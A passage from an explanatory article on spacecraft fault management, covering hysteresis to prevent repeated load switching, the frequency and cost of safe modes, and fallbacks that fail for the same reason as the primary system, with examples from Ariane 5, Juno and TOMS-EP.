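- If the fault returns tomorrow, are there enough power, propellant and spare units to survive it again?

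The New Horizons engineers knew the cause, had found no failed part and planned no similar operation before the flyby.

When the team doesn't find the cause of a fault, it can restore the functions that the fault didn't involve and keep requiring human approval for the suspect one, at least until the spacecraft has been through the same conditions again.

If unfamiliar images caused a learned component to fail, restarting the computer won't help, because a model trained on Earth will make the same mistake with the same images. The team has to retrain the model, narrow its operating limits or keep using the simpler controller.

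### Avoiding repeated switching

A fallback can remove the symptom that triggered it, and the spacecraft may then wrongly conclude that the problem is over. Battery voltage is a simple example. It drops when equipment draws current and rises again when the equipment goes off. Switching off a current *I* raises the voltage by about

Δ*V* = *I* × *R*

where *R* is the battery's internal resistance. With 10 amps and 0.1 ohms, the rise is 1 volt. If a satellite sheds loads below 26 volts and restores them above 26.5, the voltage jumps to 27 and the loads come straight back on. The voltage then falls below 26 again, and the cycle repeats.

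The gap between the two thresholds, called hysteresis, therefore has to be larger than Δ*V*. It also helps to set a minimum waiting time, such as one full orbit of charging, and to limit the number of attempts, after which the satellite stays in the fallback until a person decides.

ECSS requires fault management to avoid endless switching between a unit and its spare. For the same reason, a subsystem may not return on its own to a unit suspected of having failed. A restart of the whole spacecraft may still bring a suspect unit back into use, which is reasonable if the alternatives have failed too.

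### What a fallback costs

Safe modes are common enough to include in a mission's budget. Pujari, Imken and Lightsey (2019) describe a database of 240 occasions when interplanetary spacecraft entered safe mode. It covers 21 spacecraft, starting with NASA's Galileo, which launched in 1989. Gereshes' *Missed Thrust Events in Deep Space Trajectories* (2019), an engineer's blog post based on the original analysis of these data, gives a 60% chance that a spacecraft will enter safe mode within 200 days.

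If the rate were constant, the chance of at least one entry in *t* days would be

1 − 0.4^(*t*/200)

or 81% in a year, with an average of about 1.7 entries. If each took three days and 15 people to resolve, a mission would lose about five days of work a year and 75 person-days of staff time. The rate is a simplification and the recovery figures are invented, but a team can replace them with its own.

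The timing of a safe mode can matter more than its duration. NASA's Juno entered safe mode during its 71st close approach to Jupiter and was back to normal by 10 April 2025, according to SatNews' *NASA’s Juno back to normal operations after entering safe mode* (2025). An orbiter that loses part of one approach can usually try again on the next.

Spacecraft with electric propulsion are more sensitive to lost days, even in cruise. Their engines push so gently that they may have to run for months, so each day in safe mode loses a day of thrust. *A Statistical Analysis and Predictive Modeling of Safing Events for Interplanetary Spacecraft* cites NASA's Psyche as an example of a mission that depends on continuous thrusting. Its planners have to leave spare time in the trajectory or let the software resume thrusting after faults it understands.

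### When the fallback shares the fault

A fallback can fail for the same reason as the system it replaces. On the first flight of Europe's Ariane 5 rocket, in 1996, the main inertial unit shut down because its software couldn't handle a number that large. The backup unit, which ran the same software and measured the same motion, had already shut down a fraction of a second earlier. The rocket veered off course and broke up. New Horizons' switch to its backup computer probably worked because that computer wasn't doing the same two jobs at once.

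Safe mode can also endanger a spacecraft. TOMS-EP, a NASA satellite that measured ozone, entered safe mode on 13 December 1998 after a single event upset, in which a particle of radiation disturbs a circuit. Robertson, Sabelhaus and colleagues report in *The Recovery of TOMS-EP* that the satellite then failed to reach the mode meant for long waits and remained in one that used a lot of fuel. They blame ageing components, very unlucky starting conditions and the safe mode's logic. The satellite was two and a half years into a mission designed to last two, so tests with new components might not have exposed the problem.

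ECSS (2008) required an independent mechanism, such as a watchdog timer on a separate unit, to take over if fault-handling software was unavailable. Complete independence is hard to achieve, and even ATV's backup computer shared the main system's propellant. To find the shared dependencies that matter, a team can list everything each fallback needs and cross out whatever may be unreliable after the event that triggers it.
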